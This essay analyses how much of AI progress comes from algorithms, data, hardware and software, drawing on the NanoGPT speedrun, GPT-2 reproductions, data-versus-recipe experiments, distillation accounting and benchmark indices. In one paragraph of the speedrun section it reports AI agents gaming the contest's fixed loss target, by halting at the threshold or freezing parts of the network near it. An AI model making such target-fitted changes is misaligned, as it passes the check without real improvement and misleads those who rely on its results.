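But a method whose gain grows with scale may still look good in a small test. The transformer is the clearest case. By Sanderson's figures, the two original models took only 3.3×10^18 and 2.3×10^19 FLOP to train, and Gundlach's group measured a large advantage over the LSTM with less compute. Josephson's claim that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop is therefore too strong.

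Researchers can also test a method at several small compute budgets to see whether its advantage is growing. If a 2% reduction in loss is equivalent to a 40% change in compute, then a gain that rises by a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute should lower the loss by about another 1% relative to the old method each time, which a careful experiment can detect. The difficulty is tuning both methods equally well at every budget, which the optimizer studies disagree about.

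Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could speed up its own development, argues that such extrapolation might let progress continue without many of the largest runs. He points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford runs of that size. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced processors, far more compute than independent researchers have, and that it may be large enough to reveal many of the methods that depend on scale.

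## Training GPT-2 again at a fraction of the cost

GPT-2 is a family of language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The models are so small by current standards that hobbyists can train them in minutes or hours, and many have tried to do it faster. These attempts are useful evidence because people recorded how much time and money each one took, while most studies of algorithmic progress count only FLOP.

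The three are related by a simple formula:

cost = FLOP × price per hour / (peak FLOP per hour × utilization)

Peak FLOP per hour is the most operations the chips could perform in an hour, and utilization is the share of that peak the training run achieves. A run can therefore get cheaper because the model needs fewer operations, the chips offer more operations per dollar, or better software raises utilization.

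### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan started the NanoGPT speedrun in 2024 as a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets a target loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 4%. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had reached roughly that loss in 45 minutes with a copy of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

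Entrants keep the model at about that size and use the same stream of training text, but they can change almost anything else, including the architecture, the optimizer and the length of the passages. Because results vary from run to run, they have to train the model enough times to show that its average loss meets the target. They publish the code for every record. The table lists some of the records.

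| Date | Time (minutes) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding |
| October 4, 2024 | 24.9 | The Muon optimizer |
| October 18, 2024 | 12.0 | Newer version of PyTorch, a software library |
| November 2024 | 5.0 | Much longer passages, with faster attention software |
| January 2025 | 3.0 | Several small changes |
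| March 2026 | 1.43 | 77th record |
| May 2026 | 1.35 | Adjustable correction to the output of attention |

According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before falling again.

Most of the speedup came from ideas that already existed. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by where each idea came from. Of the total speedup of 31×, ideas taken directly from elsewhere account for 6.7×, adapted ideas for 3.0× and ideas invented for the contest for 1.6×. The borrowed ideas were also cheap to add. In a rough estimate from July, METR (2026) put the labour cost of each 1% of speedup at about $200 for the first 18 or so records and $2,500 after that, when contributors had used up most of the known techniques. Those figures leave out the work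 of inventing the techniques.

### Fewer operations or busier chips

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (March 2026), Hans Gundlach, who led the comparison of LSTMs and transformers, used the contest to check whether studies that count only FLOP miss much of the progress. Gundlach reported that they miss very little in this case. Almost all of the fall in training time came from doing fewer operations, and everything else contributed only about 1.1× over the whole contest.

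Jordan's figures support this for the first eight months. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 3, a factor of 15, while the text the model needed fell from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7. With the model's size fixed, FLOP should fall roughly in line with tokens, which leaves a speedup of about 1.1× from everything else.

The 1.1× is a net figure, though, so it understates the gains from engineering. In October and November 2024, contributors set one record by spreading the extra work of the Muon optimizer across the chips, another by upgrading PyTorch, and a third by storing some numbers in a shorter format. Together these changes made training about 1.33 times as fast, mostly without reducing FLOP. Other changes must have made each operation slower, as Muon did before contributors spread out its work. Karpathy's baseline code was also already fast because it used techniques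 such as FlashAttention, so we can learn little from the contest about how much software improved before 2024.

Gundlach puts algorithmic progress at this scale at about 1.6× a year in FLOP. The contest cut FLOP by about 28×, and Gundlach spreads this gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, treating Karpathy's baseline as a stand-in for the original GPT-2. Over the contest's own 22 months, the same gain would be more than 6× a year. Seven years is the more sensible choice because many of the early records used techniques that researchers had developed between 2019 and 2024. But the resulting rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether progress was faster or slower in any part of the period.

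The result seems to agree with Gundlach's earlier experiments, which imply 1.58× a year at around 10^18 FLOP, but the match depends on the choice of dates, and Gundlach calls it "suspiciously close". The 1.58× comes from spreading a 155× gain over 2012 to 2023. Forethought's dates of 2017 to 2025 would give about 1.9×. The 155× gain also includes the switch to transformers, which the speedrun doesn't cover. For 2019 to 2023 alone, the experiments imply a gain of 2.85×, compared with 6.77× at the speedrun's average rate. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that contestants tuned their methods too closely to the contest.

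### Larger models and tricks that fit one size

The speedrun has a second track for a model with about 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92. Gundlach found that the gains there were very similar to those on the main track. Most of them came in one step, when contributors applied the smaller model's methods to the larger one, so the methods, taken together, also worked at nearly three times the size.

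Jordan also scaled up the contest's code from October 18, 2024 to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For $233, it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Karpathy's code had needed $576, so the gain was 2.5×. On the small model, the records of that date were 3.4 to 3.75 times as fast as the baseline. Some of the advantage may therefore disappear as models get larger, although the small-model comparison uses loss and the large-model one uses a benchmark. The test also predates about 70 of the 77 records, and those later records produced a further gain of more than 8×.

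Jordan agrees that some methods probably won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a limit on how confident its raw predictions can be. Others, such as a learning rate tuned for 124 million parameters, may work only at one size rather than getting steadily better or worse as models grow. Karpathy ran into the same problem when he adapted the speedrun's methods to a larger model, and concluded that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer".

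A run can also reach a fixed target sooner through changes that help only with that target. METR gave AI agents budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026, and the best agent improved it by about 1.5%. One agent made the program stop as soon as the loss reached 3.28, and another froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The contest's maintainer would have rejected both changes as too brittle.

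Good methods can also fail in this contest. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), written by one of a team of Yale students, describes how the team set a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026 after dozens of failed experiments. Several newer optimizers failed because they rely on averages over many training steps, in one case tens of thousands, and the whole run lasts only about 1,500. They might do well in an ordinary training run. The choice of machine also affects the time. The previous record run took 81.8 seconds on the official machine and about 85.9 on rented chips of the same type, a difference several times larger than the improvement that set the new record.

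Gundlach also relied on AI models for much of the analysis. Claude assigned each record to a single category, such as architecture or optimizer, although many records combined several changes. Architecture was the largest category. Gundlach checked a sample of the labels and found them fair, but the ranking is rough. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, also estimated the FLOP behind each record, so the 1.1× figure depends on their estimates.

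### From $43,000 to $73

The cost of matching the largest GPT-2 has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, an average of 2.5-fold a year. According to *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026), OpenAI trained the original on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours. At $8 an hour per device, that cost about $43,000. Karpathy's program nanochat now trains a model that scores higher than GPT-2 on CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks, in about three hours on eight H100s. At $24 an hour for all eight, that costs $73.

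Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data without dividing the gain among them. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests a possible division:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% | Trend of 30% more FLOP per dollar each year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% | Guess |
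| Software optimization | 2.5× | 14% | Guess |
| Better data | 8× | 33% | Guess |

Byrnes chose the factors so that they multiply to exactly 600. They show that modest algorithmic progress is compatible with a 600-fold fall in cost, as Byrnes intended, but they aren't evidence that progress was modest.

Byrnes's hardware factor looks about right. A TPU v3 device could do 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour, and an H100 can do about 990 trillion for $3, which is 6.3 times as many per dollar. The other three sources must account for the remaining 94×, close to the 100× in Byrnes's table. It is much less clear how to divide the 94× among them. The speedrun reduced FLOP by 28× with the data held fixed, far more than the 5× Byrnes allows for better algorithms. If all of that carried over to nanochat, only about 1.3× would be left for better data. It surely didn't all carry over, since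 Karpathy used many of the speedrun's methods but found that some didn't help, but 5× may still be too low.

Gundlach tried a similar calculation for an earlier step, Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the largest GPT-2 for $672. This was about 74 times cheaper than the original, taking the original cost as $50,000. Gundlach attributes a factor of 11 to hardware and a factor of 3 to fewer FLOP, which leaves a factor of about 2.25 for better utilization and other software gains.

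The 3× FLOP saving depends on a guess about how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. OpenAI never disclosed the number, and published claims range from 12 passes to 100. Gundlach assumed ten. Twenty passes would double the FLOP saving to 6× and remove nearly all of the software gain, because the total cost is fixed and a larger FLOP saving leaves less to attribute to software. Gundlach rejected 20 partly because it could push the software gain below 1×, which would mean that software had become worse.

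The 11× for hardware is probably too high, which weakens that reason. It is based on a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100, which at the precision normally used for training applies only if half the numbers in a matrix are zero. For ordinary training the peak is half as high. Correcting this reduces the hardware gain to about 5.5× and doubles the software gain to about 4.5×. With twenty passes, the software gain would then be around 2×, which is plausible. Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes could easily be wrong by a factor of four, so we can't tell from this calculation whether software gains were large or negligible.

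The pattern is similar for GPT-3. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* suggests that OpenAI could now match GPT-3 with over 400 times less hardware. A factor of 170 comes from needing fewer FLOP, which leaves about 2.4 for everything else. The essay describes its estimates as very uncertain.

### Amodei's estimate and the charge of double counting

Dario Amodei's estimate of 4× a year concerns cost rather than FLOP. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he starts from Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.68× a year and guesses that the current rate is about 4×, because progress has probably sped up and because the old figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account". He counts better ways of running a model on its chips as progress, and says new generations of hardware have the same effect. If the 4× does include cheaper hardware, removing a hardware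 gain of 30% a year would reduce it to about 3×.

Byrnes thinks Amodei's claims imply a gain of at least 3,000× over seven years, which he finds far too high. Commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate. Amodei's essay supports this reading, since it refers to cost decreases like those of 2023 and 2024. If the rate rose smoothly from 1.68× a year in 2020 to 4× a year in 2025, the total gain over those five years would be about 120×, compared with about 1,000× at a constant 4× a year.

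Byrnes also suspects that Amodei counts some progress twice. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips running at 60% utilization, then buys another 1,000. Moving data between so many chips is harder, and utilization falls to 40%. Engineers rewrite the software and bring utilization back to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times as fast. The company now does twice as many useful operations per second as it did with the first 1,000 chips. But someone who credits the new chips with 2× and the engineers with 1.5× would multiply the two and get 3×.

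There are two consistent ways to account for the doubling in FLOP. An outsider who counts FLOP credits all of the growth to compute. An engineer at the company might say that the new chips alone would have raised output by a third, from 600 chips' worth of work to 800, and that better software supplied the other 1.5×. Compute then accounts for only 42% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Combining the 2× from the first account with the 1.5× from the second is an error because it counts the software improvement twice.

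This kind of work seems to be common. A reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists utilization figures for large language models from 2019 to 2025. They range from 30% for one chip in 2019 to 55% for a cluster of 12,000 in 2024, with 39% for a cluster of 32,000 in 2025. The commenter argues that most of the engineering only made up for the growing difficulty of coordinating more chips. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so it can't produce a lasting exponential gain in an outsider's figures, but it can contribute to the engineer's figures every year because each larger cluster creates new losses to recover.

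Amodei's way of counting makes sense for a company deciding how to spend its money. The engineers prevented the loss of a third of the larger cluster's potential output, and that contribution doesn't show up in a FLOP count. Amodei also used the 4× to judge whether DeepSeek-V3 had been surprisingly cheap to train. He argued that at 4× a year, a somewhat weaker model could cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier and still be on trend. That argument doesn't multiply the 4× by growth in compute, so it counts nothing twice. A forecaster who multiplied it by Epoch AI's 5× a year for training compute might well count some progress twice. Byrnes offers no evidence that Anthropic makes this mistake, and describes the charge as an attempt to make sense of a confusing passage.

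Arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers creates the same difficulty. In Byrnes's example, a new chip handles such numbers faster, but the company benefits only after its staff adapt the training method, so the saving could count as hardware or software. This ambiguity may explain why estimates for GPT-2 differ so much. METR cites an analysis by Whitfill in which training on fixed hardware became 707 times faster after 2019. Whitfill and Gundlach both put the FLOP saving at 1.6× to 1.7× a year, which leaves roughly 20× of Whitfill's total for carrying out the operations faster. That 20× includes the switch to shorter numbers. Gundlach's 2.25× largely excludes the switch, because the peak speeds Gundlach used for both the old and new machines are already those for shorter numbers.

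## Testing newer data against newer training recipes

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun all train on the same text, so their records don't measure the contribution of better data. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argued in 2025 that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much weaker Llama 2, but Alibaba trained it on a larger dataset with far more synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering. Millidge counts data as high quality when it matches the tasks developers want a model to do, often the tasks in benchmarks.

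Millidge also pointed to spending on training data. Surge AI, which sells it, had over $1 billion in revenue, according to Anson Ho's article for Epoch AI. This shows that AI companies value better data, but they may be buying it to gain new abilities rather than to save compute.

Ho finds the argument plausible, partly because newer architectures don't look different enough to explain the measured progress. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a million-fold gain. Models have also improved recently without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with methods that need more compute to be useful. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

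Comparing published models rarely shows whether better data or a better training recipe caused a gain, because developers changed both together. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matches the HellaSwag scores of two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with roughly a tenth of the compute. A commenter in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* saw this as evidence of a large gain without distillation or synthetic data. Steven Byrnes replied that the gap could come from better data, since Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books, or from DeepMind's unpublished methods.

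Millidge proposed a direct test, which was to train old and new architectures on old and new datasets with the same compute.

### Crossing recipes with datasets

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose an open training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. A recipe here means the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and similar choices.

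The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open language model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, was filtered from scrapes of the whole web by a classifier trained to pick out text likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They couldn't compare them by loss, because any held-out text would give an advantage to models trained on the dataset that most resembled it.

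The compute-equivalent gain is then the horizontal gap between two curves of score against training compute. As an invented example, suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points. If newer data adds 6.5 points at the same compute, the gain is 10^(6.5/6), or about 12×. A one-point error in the score improvement would change that result by a factor of about 1.5.

These are the gains that Patel and Han found at 10^19 FLOP, with yearly rates and shares calculated from them:

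| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain | Factor per year | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0× | 1.51× | 66% |
| Newer recipes | 3.7× | 1.24× | 34% |

Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large as the gain from recipes, which is the data multiplier divided by the recipe multiplier. Other studies divide credit on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale data contributed about 1.9 times as much as recipes.

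Multiplying the gains from newer data and newer recipes gives 44× over six years, or 1.88× a year, but Patel and Han put joint progress at only 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. The two gains may partly overlap, the curves may bend, or the difference may come from fitting noisy scores in different ways.

If all three figures describe the same move from the 2019 baseline, newer data accounts for 92% of the joint gain when it is added before the newer recipe and 52% when it is added after. The average of the two, data's Shapley value, is 72%.

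Patel and Han nevertheless conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. Their evidence is that a simple additive formula, with one effect for the dataset and another for the recipe, explains 88% of the variance in scores. But an additive formula can fit well even when the improvements overlap a lot. With the invented 6 points per tenfold increase in compute, gains of 12×, 3.7× and 15× correspond to these improvements in score over the 2019 baseline:

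| | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 0 | 6.5 |
| 2025 recipe | 3.4 | 7.1 |

Here the newer recipe adds 3.4 points with old data but only 0.6 with new data. An additive formula still explains 94% of the variance in these four scores because the data has such a large effect. The 88% figure is therefore compatible with substantial overlap between the gains from newer data and those from newer recipes.

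The 3.7× gain from newer recipes is fairly close to Byrnes's guess of 5× for better learning algorithms since GPT-2, and far below the speedrun's 28× reduction in FLOP. The speedrun figure is probably higher partly because contestants tuned their methods for one small model and one target loss. OLMo-2's designers wanted a recipe for much larger models, and Patel and Han scored it on benchmarks.

### Small models and easy tests

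The largest training runs in the experiment used about a two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for larger models. Mohri and colleagues found that such models could eventually do better without data filtering. Patel and Han also warn that the main value of newer recipes may be making large runs possible at all.

The scores are also noisy. Patel and Han trained most combinations with only one random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and other random parts of training. They ran several seeds in some cases to get better estimates. Their error ranges cover one standard deviation, so the true value would fall outside them about a third of the time even if they captured every source of error.

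Newer datasets are also larger, but this advantage doesn't show up at such small budgets. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. A model trained with GPT-4's compute would have to go through OpenWebText hundreds of times, so a larger dataset would help far more than the experiment suggests.

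Developers can imitate this shortage in small tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a ladder of increasingly large models on which the developers test every change to the recipe or data. The final run repeats some datasets many times, so the developers give the smaller models reduced datasets that must also be repeated. This helps show whether an improvement will carry over to the final run or works only with plenty of fresh text. Testing old and new recipes with both old and new data on such a ladder would be a better test of data's value at large scale.

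The choice of benchmarks probably favours newer data. Developers often judge a data filter by how much it improves scores on standard tests, so a newer dataset may contain more text that resembles those tests. Mohri and colleagues cite Saada and colleagues (2025), who found that filtering with a quality classifier can improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss on supposedly high-quality text. Hans Gundlach raises the same concern about the HellaSwag benchmark and FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. Gundlach is more willing to believe that data drives most progress on specialised tests, such as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

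Data can therefore explain most of the progress on question-answering but much less of the progress in loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly argues that data that companies pay for probably improves benchmark scores and practical uses rather than perplexity.

The experiment also ends in 2025, and the pace may have changed since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's loss figures for 13 of its models on text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The loss figures alone don't show whether data, recipes or compute caused the acceleration.

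### Better text or better use of it

Gundlach thinks much of the apparent gain from data since GPT-2 came from using data better. The evidence is Andrej Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2. Karpathy matched the largest model's HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. He estimates that OpenAI used about 100 billion tokens, which suggests a gain of 3–4×. For the smallest model, he needed fewer than 10 billion tokens, a gain of around 10× if OpenAI trained every size on the same amount.

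Karpathy changed more than the quality of the text. OpenAI had trained on a small dataset many times over and probably hadn't balanced model size and data well. The reproductions mostly used each token once and balanced the two better. Gundlach argues that the improvement came from how the data was used rather than from the data itself, and that OpenAI could have made the same kind of improvement by collecting more text of similar quality.

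Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with dataset size held fixed, gave a 2–4× gain. If the combined gain from data and its use was 10×, as in the comparison for the smallest model, better use of the data gave 2.5–5×. These figures are rough because the number of passes is uncertain and each comparison uses only one benchmark.

The gap between the 12× in Patel and Han's experiment and Gundlach's guess of 2–4× could come from the newer dataset, the different benchmarks or noise. Gundlach's guess may also be too low. Less repetition of training data probably can't explain the 12×, because OpenWebText was large enough for the experiment's budgets at 20 tokens per parameter.

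When text is scarce, a better training recipe can substitute for a lot of extra data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limited a model to 200 million tokens but did not limit compute. Stronger regularization, which discourages a model from memorising its training text, had the same effect as 2.29 times as much data, and a more elaborate recipe had the same effect as 5.17 times as much. The text stayed the same, so these gains came from the recipe, but the formula of Ho and colleagues can't separate such gains from those due to cleaner text.

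Part of this disagreement is about whether to classify a gain as algorithmic or as coming from data. Gundlach and colleagues define an algorithm to include the balance between data and parameters, so they count the Chinchilla correction as algorithmic progress. Someone measuring how much more a developer gets from each token could credit the same saving to data.

Other people have looked for data's contribution in the part of the 22,000× gain that Gundlach's group could not reproduce. The first version of that study left a gap of 3.2×. One reader pointed out that, taken naively, this would limit data's contribution to about a factor of 3 over 11 years. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, replied that the group doesn't claim that data must fill the gap, or that data explains improvements in AI abilities more broadly. Many small innovations could also fill it. The gap is also measured in loss, so even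 a small gap would not show how much benchmark scores have improved because of better data.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Developers increasingly use one model to help train another, which makes the second model appear to have needed less compute than it did. In distillation, a small model called the student learns to copy the output of a larger model called the teacher. In ordinary training, a model is shown only which token came next in the text, whereas a teacher supplies a probability for every possible token. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence that begins "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", with its last word hidden. BERT, a Google language model, gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to many other sensible endings, and the student can learn from all of them at once.

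DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, 40% fewer than BERT, the model it was distilled from. It averaged 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, or 97% of BERT's 79.5. Ho cites an estimate that training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, and concludes that distillation cut training compute by a factor of 30 to 40 at roughly the same level of ability.

The 3% may come from comparing DistilBERT with RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for much longer, rather than with BERT itself. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on eight processors for about 90 hours, or 720 processor-hours. They don't say how much compute BERT took, but they mention that RoBERTa needed 1,024 similar processors for a day, or 24,576 processor-hours. DistilBERT's total is 2.9% of that. If this is the source of the estimate, the saving relative to BERT was smaller.

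The 97% figure also makes DistilBERT look closer to BERT than it was. ELMo, an older model, scored 68.7 on the same tasks. BERT improved on that score by 10.8 points and DistilBERT by 8.3, or 77% as much. Measuring a true compute-equivalent gain would require comparing DistilBERT with an ordinarily trained model that also scored 77.0.

Even taking the 3% and 97% as they stand, the thirtyfold saving exists only if someone has already paid for the teacher. Suppose the teacher takes 100 units of compute and each student takes 3, and treat the student's score as a match. The gain then depends on how many students share the teacher's cost:

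| How the teacher's compute is counted | Compute per student | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3 | 33× |
| Shared by 100 students | 4 | 25× |
| Shared by 10 students | 13 | 7.7× |
| Charged to one student | 103 | 0.97× |

Training a teacher and distilling it into only one student takes slightly more compute than training the teacher and using it directly. *Distillation Scaling Laws* supports this with a fitted formula for student performance. Distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, when a teacher already exists or will have many students. Ordinary training is generally better when a developer has to train a teacher for a single student.

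DistilBERT also depended on its teacher's training for its starting parameters, which Sanh and colleagues copied from every other layer of BERT. When they started from random parameters instead, the GLUE average fell by 3.69 points, more than the gap between BERT and DistilBERT. DistilBERT therefore benefited from some of BERT's training compute before its own training began.

The teacher also has to run while the student learns, and *Knowledge Distillation vs. Pretraining from Scratch* (2024) says a fair comparison must include that computation. For each token, training DistilBERT takes roughly 396 million operations (six per parameter), and BERT's predictions take another 220 million (two per parameter). The usual formula, 6ND, counts only the student's training, so it would miss 36% of this total, even before adding the compute used to train BERT. The count of 720 processor-hours should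 already include the teacher's predictions, but most estimates of training compute use the formula.

Distillation also makes effective compute harder to interpret, because it can lower the measured compute needed for an existing ability without raising the limit of what developers can build. Ho points out that if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation may let developers match that model with much less compute, but it doesn't let them use another 10^25 FLOP to build a better one.

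Synthetic data creates the same accounting problem because another model, the teacher, writes the text. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Writing the text takes about 2×10^23 FLOP and training on it takes 6×10^22. The usual count includes only the training, which is less than a quarter of the total, even leaving out the compute used to train the teacher. Reusing the text to train many models would reduce the uncounted compute per model.

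Patel and Han left open whether synthetic data can extend a limited supply of human text without hurting performance. If it can't, they think the main source of pretraining progress would stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives some evidence that synthetic data can help. Long synthetic documents reduced loss on Python code and Wikipedia articles more than simple rephrasing did, and their benefit showed fewer signs of levelling off.

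That study measures gains by asking how much more real text an ordinary recipe would need to reach the same loss with unlimited compute. It uses the formula

loss = 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89

where D is the amount of real text. Lowering the part of the loss above 1.89 by 10% is therefore worth about 1.6 times as much text. This is a useful measure for a developer who is short of text, but it leaves out the compute needed to write the synthetic documents and train on them, so it can't be read as a compute-equivalent gain.

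The hidden compute may become more important as models improve. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that past improvements in data quality mostly brought training data closer to the best human work, through filtering and expert demonstrations. To go further, AI systems will have to create better examples themselves, for instance by thinking longer about each one. A yearly comparison that counted only the compute used in the final training run would then credit better data with gains that came partly from the compute used to create it.

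## Estimates from the benchmark scores of recent models

Loss has become a poor measure of how good new language models are, because much of post-training makes a model better at mathematics or at following instructions without making it better at predicting text. Researchers have therefore turned to benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. But a benchmark can distinguish models only for a limited time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that most benchmarks are useful for one to three years, which is too short to measure a long-run rate of progress.

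### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale by using the models they have in common. If models A and B both have scores on an easy test, and B and C both have scores on a hard one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C. Educational testers use a similar method for students who sat different exams. The formula is

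score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and σ, as in the ImageNet formula, keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

The group fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the group gave WinoGrande, an old test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The fit used no dates or compute figures, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose along a fairly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

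Epoch AI keeps an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It also shows why the slopes matter, using two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

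A single number can describe a model reasonably well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that every benchmark ranked the models in the same order. A single number still leaves out some information. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives it 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

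### From capability to a yearly rate

To separate algorithms from compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute and k sets how much capability rises with compute. The last term, b, stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta models, LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With k fixed, b is whatever capability remains after subtracting k ln F. Among models that set new capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year.

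Suppose now that C stays the same while b rises by Δb. Then k ln F must fall by Δb, which means that the compute needed falls by a factor of

exp(Δb/k) = exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

These estimates are fairly consistent with each other. The frontier gains 0.55 units a year, so if better algorithms supply about 0.30 of that, compute must supply the other 0.25. At this value of k, compute would have to grow about 4.5× a year, which is close to the measured rate. Algorithms would then account for 54% of the progress.

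The group also tried other methods:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, models with record capability | 6× | 1× to 50× across the three families |
| Main method, models with record b | 9× | 3× to 40× across the three families |
| k estimated from all models together | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Regression that includes the date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Direct comparison of similar models | 10× | 2× to 400× across capability levels |

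Most of the uncertainty in the main method comes from k, which is 0.20 for Llama 2 but 0.12 for Llama 3.1. A smaller k raises the estimate because compute explains less of the rise in capability, which leaves more for algorithms, and because each unit of capability is worth more compute. The estimate is 4× a year with Llama 2's k and 20× with Llama 3.1's, so the headline figure depends heavily on twelve models from one company. The researchers trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less but had no strong reason to leave it out.

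The regression avoids this by estimating k and the yearly rise in b together from a wider set of models. But like earlier fits, it can't easily separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. Leaving the date out when estimating k probably makes the estimate of algorithmic progress too low, because k then includes some of the benefit of better methods. Much of the difference between roughly 3× and 20× comes from whether the regression includes a term for the date.

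For the direct comparison, the group sorted models into overlapping bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide. Within a band it started with the first model whose compute was known, picked out each later model that used less compute than all the earlier ones, and fitted a line if there were at least three. The results vary widely. The band from 0.9 to 1.2 gives 3× a year and the band from 1.2 to 1.5 gives 400×, a difference that is surely due more to having so few models in each band than to algorithms. The group also compared models with similar compute. Their capability rose by a median of about 0.4 units a year, which at the average k is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 11.

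### The cheapest model at each level

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher mainly compared models directly. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For several scores on the index, Scher found each model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model had needed, then fitted a line to those models' compute over time. The table gives some of the results.

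| Index level | Models on the line | Period covered | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
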